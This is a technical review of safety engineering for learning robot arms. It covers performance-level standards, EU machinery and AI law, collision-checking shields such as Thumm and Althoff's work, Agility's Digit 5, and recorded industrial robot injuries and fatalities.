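ISO 13849 defines performance levels, from a to e, for the reliability of a safety function. A function at level d must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. DGUV asks for level d with a category 3 design, in which a single fault does not disable the protection. For force-limited work, it usually expects monitoring of force or torque, speed and position. Speed monitoring is necessary because the arm keeps moving while it reacts.

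According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition gives each safety function its own default, whereas the old editions required level d and category 3 for all of them. An emergency stop needs level c. A protective stop, triggered by a device such as a light curtain, needs level d, as does the function that holds the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 also creates a class of very weak robots, which usually need only level b, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* mentions a new test for their maximum force.

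An engineer could hardly prove that a learned policy reaches performance level d. Testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur less than once in a million hours. Google's waste-sorting project collected 9,527 hours in total, or 0.3% of that. After any update to the policy, the hours already completed might also no longer count as evidence.

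A separate function that compares a measured speed with a fixed number is much easier to assess, because engineers can calculate its failure rate from its parts and design. DGUV also requires that nobody be able to deselect or change the limits in a way that creates a hazard. The policy and any program that retrains it should also be unable to do so.

### European machinery law

ISO 10218 is voluntary, but European law gives manufacturers a reason to follow it. A machine that complies with a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission listed both parts of the new edition on 7 September 2026.

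That listing is under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces on 20 January 2027. Unlike the Directive, the Regulation contains rules for machines that learn, which it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour". The risk assessment must cover hazards from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve after sale. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, which for a learning arm comes close to a legal duty to have a workspace limit. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time.

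The Regulation is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function itself. If a self-evolving component decides whether a person is too close, for instance, an independent body must assess it. This rule should not apply to a policy that only chooses motions under a conventional safety function, which adds a practical reason to keep the limit outside the policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects outside assessments to raise costs for some businesses, while manufacturers of lower-risk machines can still assess their own products.

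How the rules apply is less clear for a policy that engineers train once and freeze before delivery, because it came from machine learning but no longer evolves. If the factory retrains the policy for each new product, as AgiBot promises for its robots, the answer may depend on who retrains it and whether the manufacturer planned for the retraining.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the directly applicable rules for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

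The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for automation or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned policy is arguably just automation if an independent function keeps every contact within the limits, because a bad decision by the policy then endangers nobody. Without such a function, the policy would seem to qualify as a safety component.

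Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' safeguards uncertain for two years, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of the reason. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, presents the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as a reorganization of duties and points out that the Regulation's basic safety requirements still apply to machines with AI. It concedes, however, that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The criticism is fair for the AI-specific duties, but even without those duties, a manufacturer whose robot arm can crush a hand has to prevent that in 2027.

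BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218 Part 2, matches its clauses to the requirements of the old Directive and warns that the presumption of conformity lasts only as long as the standard is listed. The standard would presumably need a new listing to give manufacturers the same presumption under the new Regulation. ISO's summary of the main changes in Part 2 mentions cybersecurity but not machine learning, so a manufacturer whose arm keeps learning after sale will have to work out much of the risk assessment without detailed guidance from the standard.

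## Checking learned motions for collisions with people and obstacles

With only fixed limits on speed and force, an arm has to move as if someone were always about to touch it. A program that tracks where people are and accounts for how fast they can move could let the arm run at full speed while nobody is within reach. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich built a safety shield for learned policies on this principle.

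### One cycle of the shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, used a policy that chooses new target joint angles every 200 milliseconds. The shield plans a smooth motion towards those angles and repeats the following steps every 4 milliseconds:

1. It takes the measured positions of the person's joints and works out everywhere each body part could be before the arm has stopped.
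2. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the planned motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path.
3. It encloses each link of the arm and each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, and checks whether an arm capsule could overlap a body capsule at any moment before the arm is at rest.
4. If none could overlap, the arm carries out those 4 milliseconds, and the new braking manoeuvre becomes its fallback. Otherwise it runs the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

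After a few cycles of braking, the arm may be slow enough to pass a new check and continue. With the published settings, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.225 seconds to stop. In that time, a person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m, and a part of the arm 0.6 m from the joint's axis travels another 0.14 m, so the person and the arm must be about 0.59 m apart when braking starts. At a quarter of its top speed, the joint stops in 0.075 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.16 m, so a slow arm can keep working close to someone.

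The frequent checks also reduce the distance at which the arm must stop for a person. If the shield checked each 200-millisecond action only once, before the action began, it would have to allow for the person's movement during both the action and the stop. The person could cover 0.85 m in that time, instead of 0.45 m.

### What the proof covers

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. In each cycle, it either takes a step after which a verified stop is still available or begins the stop it verified earlier. It therefore always has a verified stop, however long it runs and whatever action the policy outputs. Under Thumm and Althoff's assumptions, this proves that the arm is stationary before anyone can touch it, although a person can still walk into the stationary arm.

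The first assumption is that the system can measure every joint of the person's body to within a known error, for example with motion capture. A person the cameras miss has no capsule, so the proof does not cover them. Light curtains would also work, but they provide less information, so the arm would have to be more cautious.

The second assumption is that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from a standard on positioning safety equipment. Someone who lunges to catch a falling part could well move faster. At 3 m/s, a hand would travel 0.68 m during the arm's 0.225-second stop, 0.23 m further than the shield allowed for.

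Finally, the arm must brake as planned. The 2022 version assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Later versions allow for a bounded error, but someone still has to establish that bound for the actual arm, and a worn brake or a heavier tool could invalidate it.

### How the shield changes what the policy learns

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a recording of a person walking to a table and using a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm and the starting time by up to a second. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, about 20% of the 6,000 training attempts (roughly 1,200) ended in a collision while the arm was moving, compared with none with the shield.

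Both policies ended with a success rate of about 65%. With the shield, about 10% of attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. The policy without the shield learned slightly faster.

In the second experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path to the target. Without the shield, the policy hit the person in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts later, and it never learned to reach the target. With the shield, the arm stopped before hitting the person, the attempt continued, and the policy learned to reach the target by going around the person.

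The reward may have put the unshielded policy at a disadvantage in the comparison. Every step that did not reach the target scored −1, and a collision ended the attempt. This can give a policy an incentive to crash early, as described for the polishing arm in Aachen. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions, but it didn't improve training.

A policy that trains behind a shield can also come to depend on it. Because interventions carry little penalty, the policy may keep moving the arm toward a person until the shield brakes it. These stops are abrupt, since emergency braking in the 2022 settings is five times as strong as the arm's normal acceleration. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found that the shield intervened in up to 7.5% of steps early in training and in 2.5% of a trained policy's steps, which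 at five actions a second is one hard stop every eight seconds on average.

Penalizing interventions is the obvious remedy, but the penalty was hard to set. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while a penalty of 0.1 taught the policy to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed. A constrained objective with a set limit on interventions, trained with the multiplier method described earlier, did better in navigation. It failed in the task with an arm and a person, even after an extensive search for good settings.

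Thumm and colleagues had more success with a second check before each action begins. If the whole action followed by a stop could lead to an intervention, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or moves the target to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. Both methods reduced interventions to about 0.25% of steps, or one every 80 seconds at the same step rate. Random replacement did not reduce performance in the arm task, and moving the target reduced it slightly. The fast shield kept running, so a poor replacement could waste time but not remove the protection.

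The trained policies also ran on a real six-joint Schunk arm near a person. The arm consistently reached its targets, and with the extra check it moved away from the person more smoothly. This was a video demonstration, without a count of attempts or interventions.

### Allowing slow contact

A shield that always stops the arm before contact prevents it from handing someone a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a set of simulated tasks for an arm and a person, therefore adds a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact. Contact at that speed is very gentle, but the last 5 cm of a handover would take ten seconds.

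Learned policies solved only some of these tasks. They could reach targets and, with help from a hand-written expert, pick and place objects almost every time. They were less successful at lifting an object together with a person and at handing one over. None of the methods learned to take an object from a person or to build a stack together with one. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to complex handling and unpredictable human movement, which the policy must deal with even if the shield works perfectly.

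The later version, called SARA shield, limits the arm's kinetic energy instead of using one very low speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lets the arm touch a person if its energy is below a limit that depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and the kind of contact. For a hand hit by a hard edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. The test arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the contact point, so these limits correspond to roughly 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

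In each cycle, the shield checks whether the arm could trap someone. It rules out trapping if the gap between the arm and the nearest surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from that surface. It makes a similar check between pairs of links, and it adds the widths of body parts that could be stacked, such as one hand on top of the other. The engineer has to supply a model of the tables and walls. Body widths come from a German standard and cover 95% of people, so someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person is working there.

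This version assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s, a lower maximum than in 2022, and that they do not move into the arm in a way that makes the contact worse. A 0.6 kg hand moving at 1.6 m/s has 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, more than the 0.49 joules the shield allows for a blunt blow to the hand. Someone who swings a hand into the arm can therefore exceed the limit even if the arm is barely moving.

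The energy limit for a free hand is 2 joules from a wedge-shaped tool, four times the limit for a blunt one. The blunt limit comes from ISO's limits, which deal largely with pain. The wedge limit comes from a study of skin injuries and depends on the assumption that human skin behaves like an animal's dew claw. The shield may therefore prevent a wedge from breaking the skin but still allow a painful blow.

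Thumm and colleagues tested trapping by driving the Schunk arm against a force-measuring device. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck pendulums weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and the energy it transferred to them also stayed below the limits.

These tests support the calculation of the arm's energy, but they don't test the tracking, because the researchers entered the person's position by hand. The shield limits only the first peak of force in a trapping contact. To relieve the lasting force, the researchers added a separate reaction that responded within a tenth of a second. It relied on a force sensor at the end-effector, which would not detect trapping at the robot's elbow.

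### The objection that checking stops the work

The usual objection to collision checks is that they are too cautious to be useful. A check that allows for every movement a person could make will often stop the arm because of movements the person doesn't make, and a factory may then switch the check off or put the fence back around the robot.

Thumm and colleagues measured how much of its planned motion a simulated arm completed under different safety rules. They recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each, and then simulated the arm moving back and forth in the same space. The table gives the results for a blunt tool.

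| Safety rule | Planned motion completed | Provably safe under the 2024 assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact, as in 2022 | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit energy and treat every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
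| Limit energy and check for trapping | 92.6% | Yes |

If someone worked beside the arm for an eight-hour shift, the arm could move for about half an hour under the first rule, less than five hours under the 2022 shield and almost seven and a half hours under the 2024 version. The objection therefore holds for simple zones and, to some extent, for the 2022 shield, but it is much weaker against the 2024 version.

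Most of the improvement over 2022 comes from allowing contact, which adds 23 percentage points. The check for trapping adds another 10. In a factory that cannot accept any contact, perhaps because the arm carries a blade, the figure would fall back to about 59%.

The real arm was switched off while people worked, so the recordings don't show how they might flinch, wait or reach past a moving arm. However, a test with a moving arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for the 2024 shield and 55.9% for the version that stops before contact. The arm in these tests also repeated a fixed movement between two places, so the 2024 figures don't show whether a learned policy would do better by going round people or worse by exploring near them.

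A larger arm would also lose more time, because the permitted speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the arm's effective mass. An arm with four times the effective mass may move only half as fast when contact is possible. The results depend on motion tracking. A light curtain would detect only that someone had entered, so the shield would have to allow for them being almost anywhere inside.

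Thumm and colleagues call the 2024 approach certifiable because it accounts for delays and measurement errors, but this does not mean it has been certified. Under the DGUV guidance described earlier, the tracking system, the brakes and the computer that runs the checks would all have to be safety functions before a factory could rely on them in its measurements.

### Collisions along the whole arm

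The shield covers every link, but many learning systems control only the end-effector and leave the elbow to follow. In *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris (2021) added built-in avoidance to a variable-impedance controller called VICES. The policy still chooses the end-effector's movement and stiffness. The new controller, RMP-VICES, also places points along the arm and brakes any point that is moving towards a known obstacle. It gives this braking the weight

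(speed towards the obstacle)² ÷ (distance)⁴

Halving the distance makes the weight 16 times as large, and a point moving away gets a weight of zero. The controller blends this braking with the policy's command and a similar rule that keeps joints away from the ends of their range.

In simulated training, this reduced the rate of joint-limit violations by more than 90% in all three tasks. The collision rate fell by 40% when the arm opened a door and by 55% when it pushed a block. Shaw and colleagues then placed two new obstacles in the workspace and ran 100 attempts per task with the best trained policies.

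| Task | Collisions with VICES | Collisions with RMP-VICES | Joint-limit violations with VICES | Joint-limit violations with RMP-VICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 56 | 25 | 44 | 22 |
| Opening a door | 61 | 5 | 36 | 11 |
| Pushing a block | 93 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary controller committed a violation in every path-following attempt, and each violation ended the attempt. Over all three tasks, violations fell from 290 in 300 attempts to 82. More than a quarter of attempts therefore still ended in a violation, even though the controller knew the exact position and shape of every obstacle.

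Some violations probably remain because avoidance is only one term in a blend, so a strong command from the policy can outweigh it. Shaw and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee and needs a lot of tuning. In door opening with the new obstacles, avoidance lowered the average reward by 38%, partly because the controller discouraged the raised elbow that the ordinary policy had learned to use. In path following, however, the policy learned faster with avoidance during training, since fewer attempts ended early at a joint limit.

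Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, assume instead that some contacts are unavoidable because nobody has a complete map of the scene. Like the Franka arm's collision stop, their controller detects contact from the arm's own joints, but it also subtracts the force measured at the end-effector to isolate contact along the arm.

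A Franka Panda has seven joints but needs only six to position and orient its tool, so the elbow can swing while the tool stays still. Normally a weak controller holds the arm in a preferred posture. On contact, the program removes the part of that controller's force that pushes against the obstacle, so the elbow can give way while the tool continues its task.

In a test of the new controller, a real arm wiped ink off a whiteboard using a policy learned in simulation. A piece of black foam, which the policy had not encountered before, made the arm swing to the right, where a researcher was holding a plastic bottle. An ordinary variable-impedance controller noticeably crushed the bottle, while the new controller pressed with about a third of the force and didn't deform it. When someone pushed the arm during wiping, the tool moved less than 1 cm off course with the new controller, compared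 with up to 4 cm with the ordinary one.

The arm still made contact, and the controller can respond only once the external torque at a joint exceeds 1.5 N·m. That is 5 N at 0.3 m from the joint's axis but 30 N at 5 cm, so the controller may not respond to a finger caught close to a joint. The elbow also needs free space to move away from the contact. If the tool's movement drives the forearm into a trapped hand, a controller that keeps the tool so accurately on course could continue to push. Zhu and colleagues tested one task and a few staged contacts, too few to estimate how often this would occur.

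The two methods would work well together, because RMP-VICES prevents many collisions with known obstacles and the contact-safe framework softens collisions with unknown ones. Neither tracks a moving person, and neither can replace the Munich shield where someone works within the arm's reach. The obstacle map in Google's waste-sorting robots provided a comparable check but did not predict where people would move.

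### Agility Robotics' Digit 5

On September 15, 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged, two-armed robot for factories and warehouses. The company's earlier robots worked behind barriers, but Digit 5 works near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Koetsier (2026) also mentioned the end of safety cages in the headline of *Agility Launches Digit 5*.

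Two-legged robots are harder to stop because they fall over when they lose power, whereas an arm bolted to a table can brake and hold still. 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) lists Digit 5 at 129 kg and 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases more than 1,100 joules, about 700 times the Munich shield's limit for a blunt blow to the chest. Limiting the force of the arms would not reduce that energy.

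Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, published before the launch, explains that an earlier version of the robot was connected to an external safety controller and fell if communication failed. The company then put a separate safety computer on board, which can intervene when the main control system makes a bad decision. It also added a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has halted without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

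Digit 5 adds the ability to detect people nearby, using new sensors and AI algorithms, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, Claims Journal reports. It also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The detection runs on an Nvidia computer. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says the robot must first recognize a human, as opposed to a pillar, and then power off parts of itself.

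Agility calls this "cooperative safety" and defines it as working in the same space as people at a safe distance. By that definition, Digit 5 is not meant to touch anyone, so it is closer to the 2022 shield than to the 2024 one. Agility has not published the distance. If the robot walked at 1 m/s, needed 0.2 seconds to recognize someone and took one second to sit, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s would have to be about 2.6 m away when the sensors first detected them. At blind corners the person might be much closer, so the robot would have to slow down before each one.

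In its account, the company describes the safety computer and the Nvidia hardware but gives no certificate or performance level for either, and it names no other certified part. The Bloomberg report doesn't mention certification. A news listing, *agility robotics*, includes a November 2025 headline about a safety approval recognized by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The headline appeared ten months before Digit 5, so the approval may not cover the new robot or its detection of people.

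There is also no finished standard for certifying the whole robot. Agility says that expert groups are still writing ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial robots that have to balance, and that its own staff help lead such work. This is normal for technical standards, but it means the company is helping to write requirements its own robots will have to meet. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation takes effect. The regulation has stricter rules for safety functions that keep learning after sale.

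There is little independent evidence so far. Agility told McKinsey that it had solved the problem of working safely near people, but it has not published its rate of missed detections, stopping distances or number of unnecessary stops. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Because the earlier models had to stay behind barriers, those hours are evidence of how reliably the robots work, but hardly any evidence of how safely they operate when people walk past. Claims Journal itself says that legged robots are still less predictable near people, and a bigger risk, than similar wheeled ones.

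The objection about lost work applies here too. If someone passed every five minutes and the robot needed 30 seconds to sit, wait and stand up again, it would lose a tenth of its working time. In a busy aisle, it might spend most of the day sitting. According to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, the first customers are due to receive the robot in December 2026, with wider use to follow once Agility has gathered operational and safety data.

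## Recorded injuries and damage, and which safeguards failed

Digit 5 has no accident record yet, but US agencies have investigated injuries from older robots since the 1980s. The official records and injury studies discussed below, and the learning experiments described so far, document no case of an arm striking or crushing a person while running a policy learned by reinforcement. The closest case is the back pain that Ibarz and colleagues reported among people who reset experiments by hand.

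This is weak evidence that learned arms are safe. The data behind the US counts include details such as whether a robot was mobile or caged, but not what kind of software moved it. The data also end between 2017 and 2022, before AgiBot announced its pilot line.

These records can show why people enter a robot's reach and which protections fail when they do, but not how often a learned policy makes an unexpected movement, because most of the robots probably repeated fixed programs. An older OSHA manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair rather than normal operation. Training by reinforcement is a long period of testing and setup. In the six-hour run by Fang and colleagues, a person restored the scene 30 times. At that rate, someone would reach into the arm's workspace 40 times in an eight-hour shift.

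### A restart to check a repair

On March 29, 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to confirm that the problem was fixed. The cell's three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot moved down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture for holding parts, where a probe pierced the skull. The public incident register The Machine Record reproduces OSHA's summary of the death (number 104653.015) in *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*.

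OSHA's summary mentions no fence, interlock or reduced-speed mode, so it is unclear whether the worker bypassed a safeguard or the cell lacked one. When someone has to watch a robot from inside its cell, the robot is normally limited to a low speed and the person holds an enabling device, a switch that stops the robot when released. Here the operator restarted the robots, which suggests that the worker had no such switch.

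Holding a robot's ordinary controls is not enough to keep a worker safe. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes a 1994 death at a wheel manufacturer, where a worker inside a machine held the robot's controls while adjusting it for a different wheel size. The worker bent over to check the settings, apparently activated the robot by accident, and was crushed against a wheel.

In the 2018 case, a force limit alone would probably not have protected the worker. DGUV's table allows up to 130 N on a trapped skull. Applied through a probe with a 1 mm² tip, that force produces 100 times the highest pressure the table permits on the skull, and the pressure limits are not meant for needles.

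A speed limit was more likely to help. A robot takes two seconds to descend half a metre at 250 mm/s, the usual maximum for reduced speed, but only a third of a second at 1.5 m/s, which is about as long as a person needs to react. Even the slower speed helps only if the person notices the movement and has room to get away.

The two uneventful cycles may also have made the worker confident about where the robot would go next. That confidence is partly justified when a robot repeats a fixed program, but a policy that responds to camera images or is still exploring may take a different path on the third cycle, so watching it first offers less protection.

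### A closed door with someone behind it

On February 5, 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines (OSHA summary 113677.015, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*).

A door interlock normally stops the machine when the door opens. It monitors only the door, so its signal is the same whether the closed cell is empty or has someone inside. OSHA's summary doesn't explain why the worker closed the door or what started the arm. One plausible reason for closing the door is that the laser would not run with it open, and the worker needed to see the laser run to find the fault.

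A speed limit could have reduced this injury considerably. Assuming an effective mass of 100 kg for the arm, a mass of 40 kg for the worker's torso and a stiffness of 10 N/mm for the abdomen, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum speed of 0.41 m/s to stay within the 220 N limit for a brief impact. If the worker's back was against a wall, the maximum falls to 0.22 m/s. An arm moving at 2 m/s would exert about 1,070 N on a worker who was free to recoil, almost five times the limit.

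In many cells, the arm may run at full speed whenever the door is closed. A speed limit that applies only while the door is open would have been off when the worker was injured. The worker needed a limit that stayed on until someone confirmed the cell was empty, or a sensor that could detect a person inside.

### Cells that restart during repairs

The standard protection for anyone who enters a cell is lockout. The worker switches off the power, releases stored energy such as compressed air, and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn the power back on.

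On June 18, 2016, a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts supplier in Alabama. When a 20-year-old worker entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault, the robot restarted and crushed her, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016). OSHA announced 23 violations, and the trade publication ISHN reports that the wilful ones included failing to use lockout-type procedures and letting workers enter a robot cell without shutting it down. OSHA's head at the time, David Michaels, also blamed production pressure, since workers at Kia and Hyundai suppliers often had to work six or seven days a week.

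SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* recounts a similar death on December 2, 2024. An 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. But nothing kept it stopped while the worker was inside, and a coworker who didn't know anyone was there reset the machine from the control panel.

Michigan State University investigated another death in which the worker had not put a lock on the key to the cell's gate. Opening the gate should have shut the robots down. When coworkers found the worker, the gate was closed, the key was in place and the cell was running in automatic mode. Coworkers knew the robot had problems when its sensors failed to detect a part.

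These faults may also explain some of the restarts. A robot waiting for a sensor signal can start moving as soon as someone cleans the sensor or puts a part in front of it. That may have happened in Alabama, although the published accounts do not establish what restarted the robot.

An automated training program can create the same hazard. If the arm begins a new attempt as soon as its camera detects the cube back on the table, the hand that put it there may still be within reach. A start button outside the workspace would help a person working alone. With two people, one could press the button while the other is still reaching in, as in the 2024 death. Each person who enters therefore needs a lock or key that keeps the arm stopped.

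### What the published counts cover

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of work deaths for words such as "robot" and "cobot", checked each match by hand, and found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. Someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 cases. The records describe the maintenance in 17 of these, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

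*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines non-fatal injuries using the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. It identifies 77 robot accidents. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke people's legs and feet. The paper calls for collision avoidance that can detect individual limbs and fingers. A force sensor in the wrist would not be enough, because it does not measure the gripper's squeeze.

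*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also covers milder injuries. Three reviewers judged whether each of the 2,399 claims that matched the search terms involved a robot, and 1,076 were confirmed. About 85% of the confirmed claims involved at most a week away from work. For comparison, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examines reported accidents in South Korea.

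| Place and period | What the study counted | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 1.6 |
| Part of the United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 | 10 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 54 |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Reported accidents that injured operators | 369 | 34 |

The totals depend heavily on what counts as an injury. Ohio alone had about five times as many claims a year as there were accidents in the severe injury reports, mainly because most claims were for cuts, bruises and strains that employers don't have to report to OSHA as severe.

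Many of the Ohio injuries also had little to do with the force of a moving arm. Overexertion, falls, slips and trips made up 31% of claims, and a force limit would not have prevented an injury such as a back strain from lifting a gripper. The robot had no power in 202 of the 724 claims where reviewers could tell whether it was powered.

Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as "collaborative", a label they applied to shared tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding. They found a cage in 150 claims, no cage in 336 and too little information to tell in the rest. The 76% figure shows that people often work close to robots, but it does not measure how many injuries force-limited robots caused or test ISO's contact limits.

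The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. If the number of robots in Ohio grew, as it did worldwide, the risk per robot fell by even more. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed to the decline, but they had no reliable employee counts and so could not calculate an injury rate. The effect of the standards is also unproven because a shift by large employers to insuring themselves would produce the same decline.

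### Injuries missing from the counts

All of these studies probably miss injuries. Layne searched short descriptions for "robot" or a similar word, and he believes this led to an undercount. The descriptions also became more detailed over time, so better reporting may explain part of the increase in deaths where maintenance was mentioned, from 42% up to 2004 to 73% afterwards.

Counts based on keyword searches can miss robot injuries and include unrelated deaths. The 2019 injury behind the interlocked door is missing from OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot", although the list includes an accident from six days later in which a robot arm pinned a worker against a heated mould. The list also includes a death from natural causes.

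Severe injury reports cover only 32 of 54 states and territories because the others run their own safety programmes, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. Michigan, one of the states not covered, tied with Ohio for the most robot deaths in Layne's study, with six each. The Ohio claims leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation.

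Laboratory accidents are probably even less likely to appear in injury records. The severe injury reports would not include a researcher's bruised hand, and an unpaid student might have no right to compensation. If an arm breaks only its own gripper, there is no injury to report.

Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed accident descriptions, and Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number. For a learning arm, the model number would not be enough, because the same Franka arm can follow a script in the morning and run a new policy in the afternoon. Investigators would also need the policy version, the controller's force and speed settings, and a log of the last commands. Many training programs already store this information.

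### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious recent claims about force come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he warned the robots could fracture a human skull.

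Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) summarizes the complaint in which Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests. During a malfunction, a robot allegedly punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep, and narrowly missed an employee. Gruendel also alleges that the company dropped a plan to certify its emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Employees allegedly stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

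Figure denies this. According to Kalil, a spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel lost his job because his work was not good enough, and that the company would prove his allegations false in court. These accounts date from 2025, when Figure had not yet filed its response.

Pain thresholds differ across the body, so "20 times" does not correspond to a single force. If Gruendel's baseline was similar to the 130 N limit for the skull, the tests produced about 2,600 N. If it was similar to the 280 N limit for a brief impact on the hand, they produced about 5,600 N. Under the impact estimate used earlier, a 10 kg moving mass hitting a hard surface at 2.6 m/s produces 2,600 N. The alleged force is therefore physically plausible for a fast-moving humanoid, but this is far from proof that the tests were sound or that the robot would reach that speed near a person.

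It is also unclear what software controlled the robot. Figure has a learned model called Helix, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, but Kalil mentions it only when discussing the company's move into homes. An impact test may use a scripted swing, and a faulty sensor or motor controller could have caused the punch. Even if the allegations are true, they are not evidence that a policy learned by reinforcement caused damage.

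The absence of an emergency stop or barrier would be serious whatever software controlled the arm. An emergency stop is a poor defence against a sudden punch, because the arm may hit something before anyone can press the button. A barrier would have protected the employee regardless of what caused the malfunction. An independent speed limit would also have reduced the damage, unless the malfunction disabled it.

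### Worn and broken hardware in learning experiments

No agency collects reports of broken grippers, so most of the evidence comes from the little that researchers choose to mention. The Google fleet paper includes no repair log, and the five failures in Aachen were violations of a limit that may not have caused any damage.

Telrandhe and Sharma are more open about repairs to their small arm, whose wrist needed refitting early in the tests. If that was the only repair in their 51 minutes of robot time, the true average time between repairs could be anywhere from nine minutes to 34 hours. One repair shows that wear matters on a cheap arm, but it is too little data to plan a maintenance schedule.

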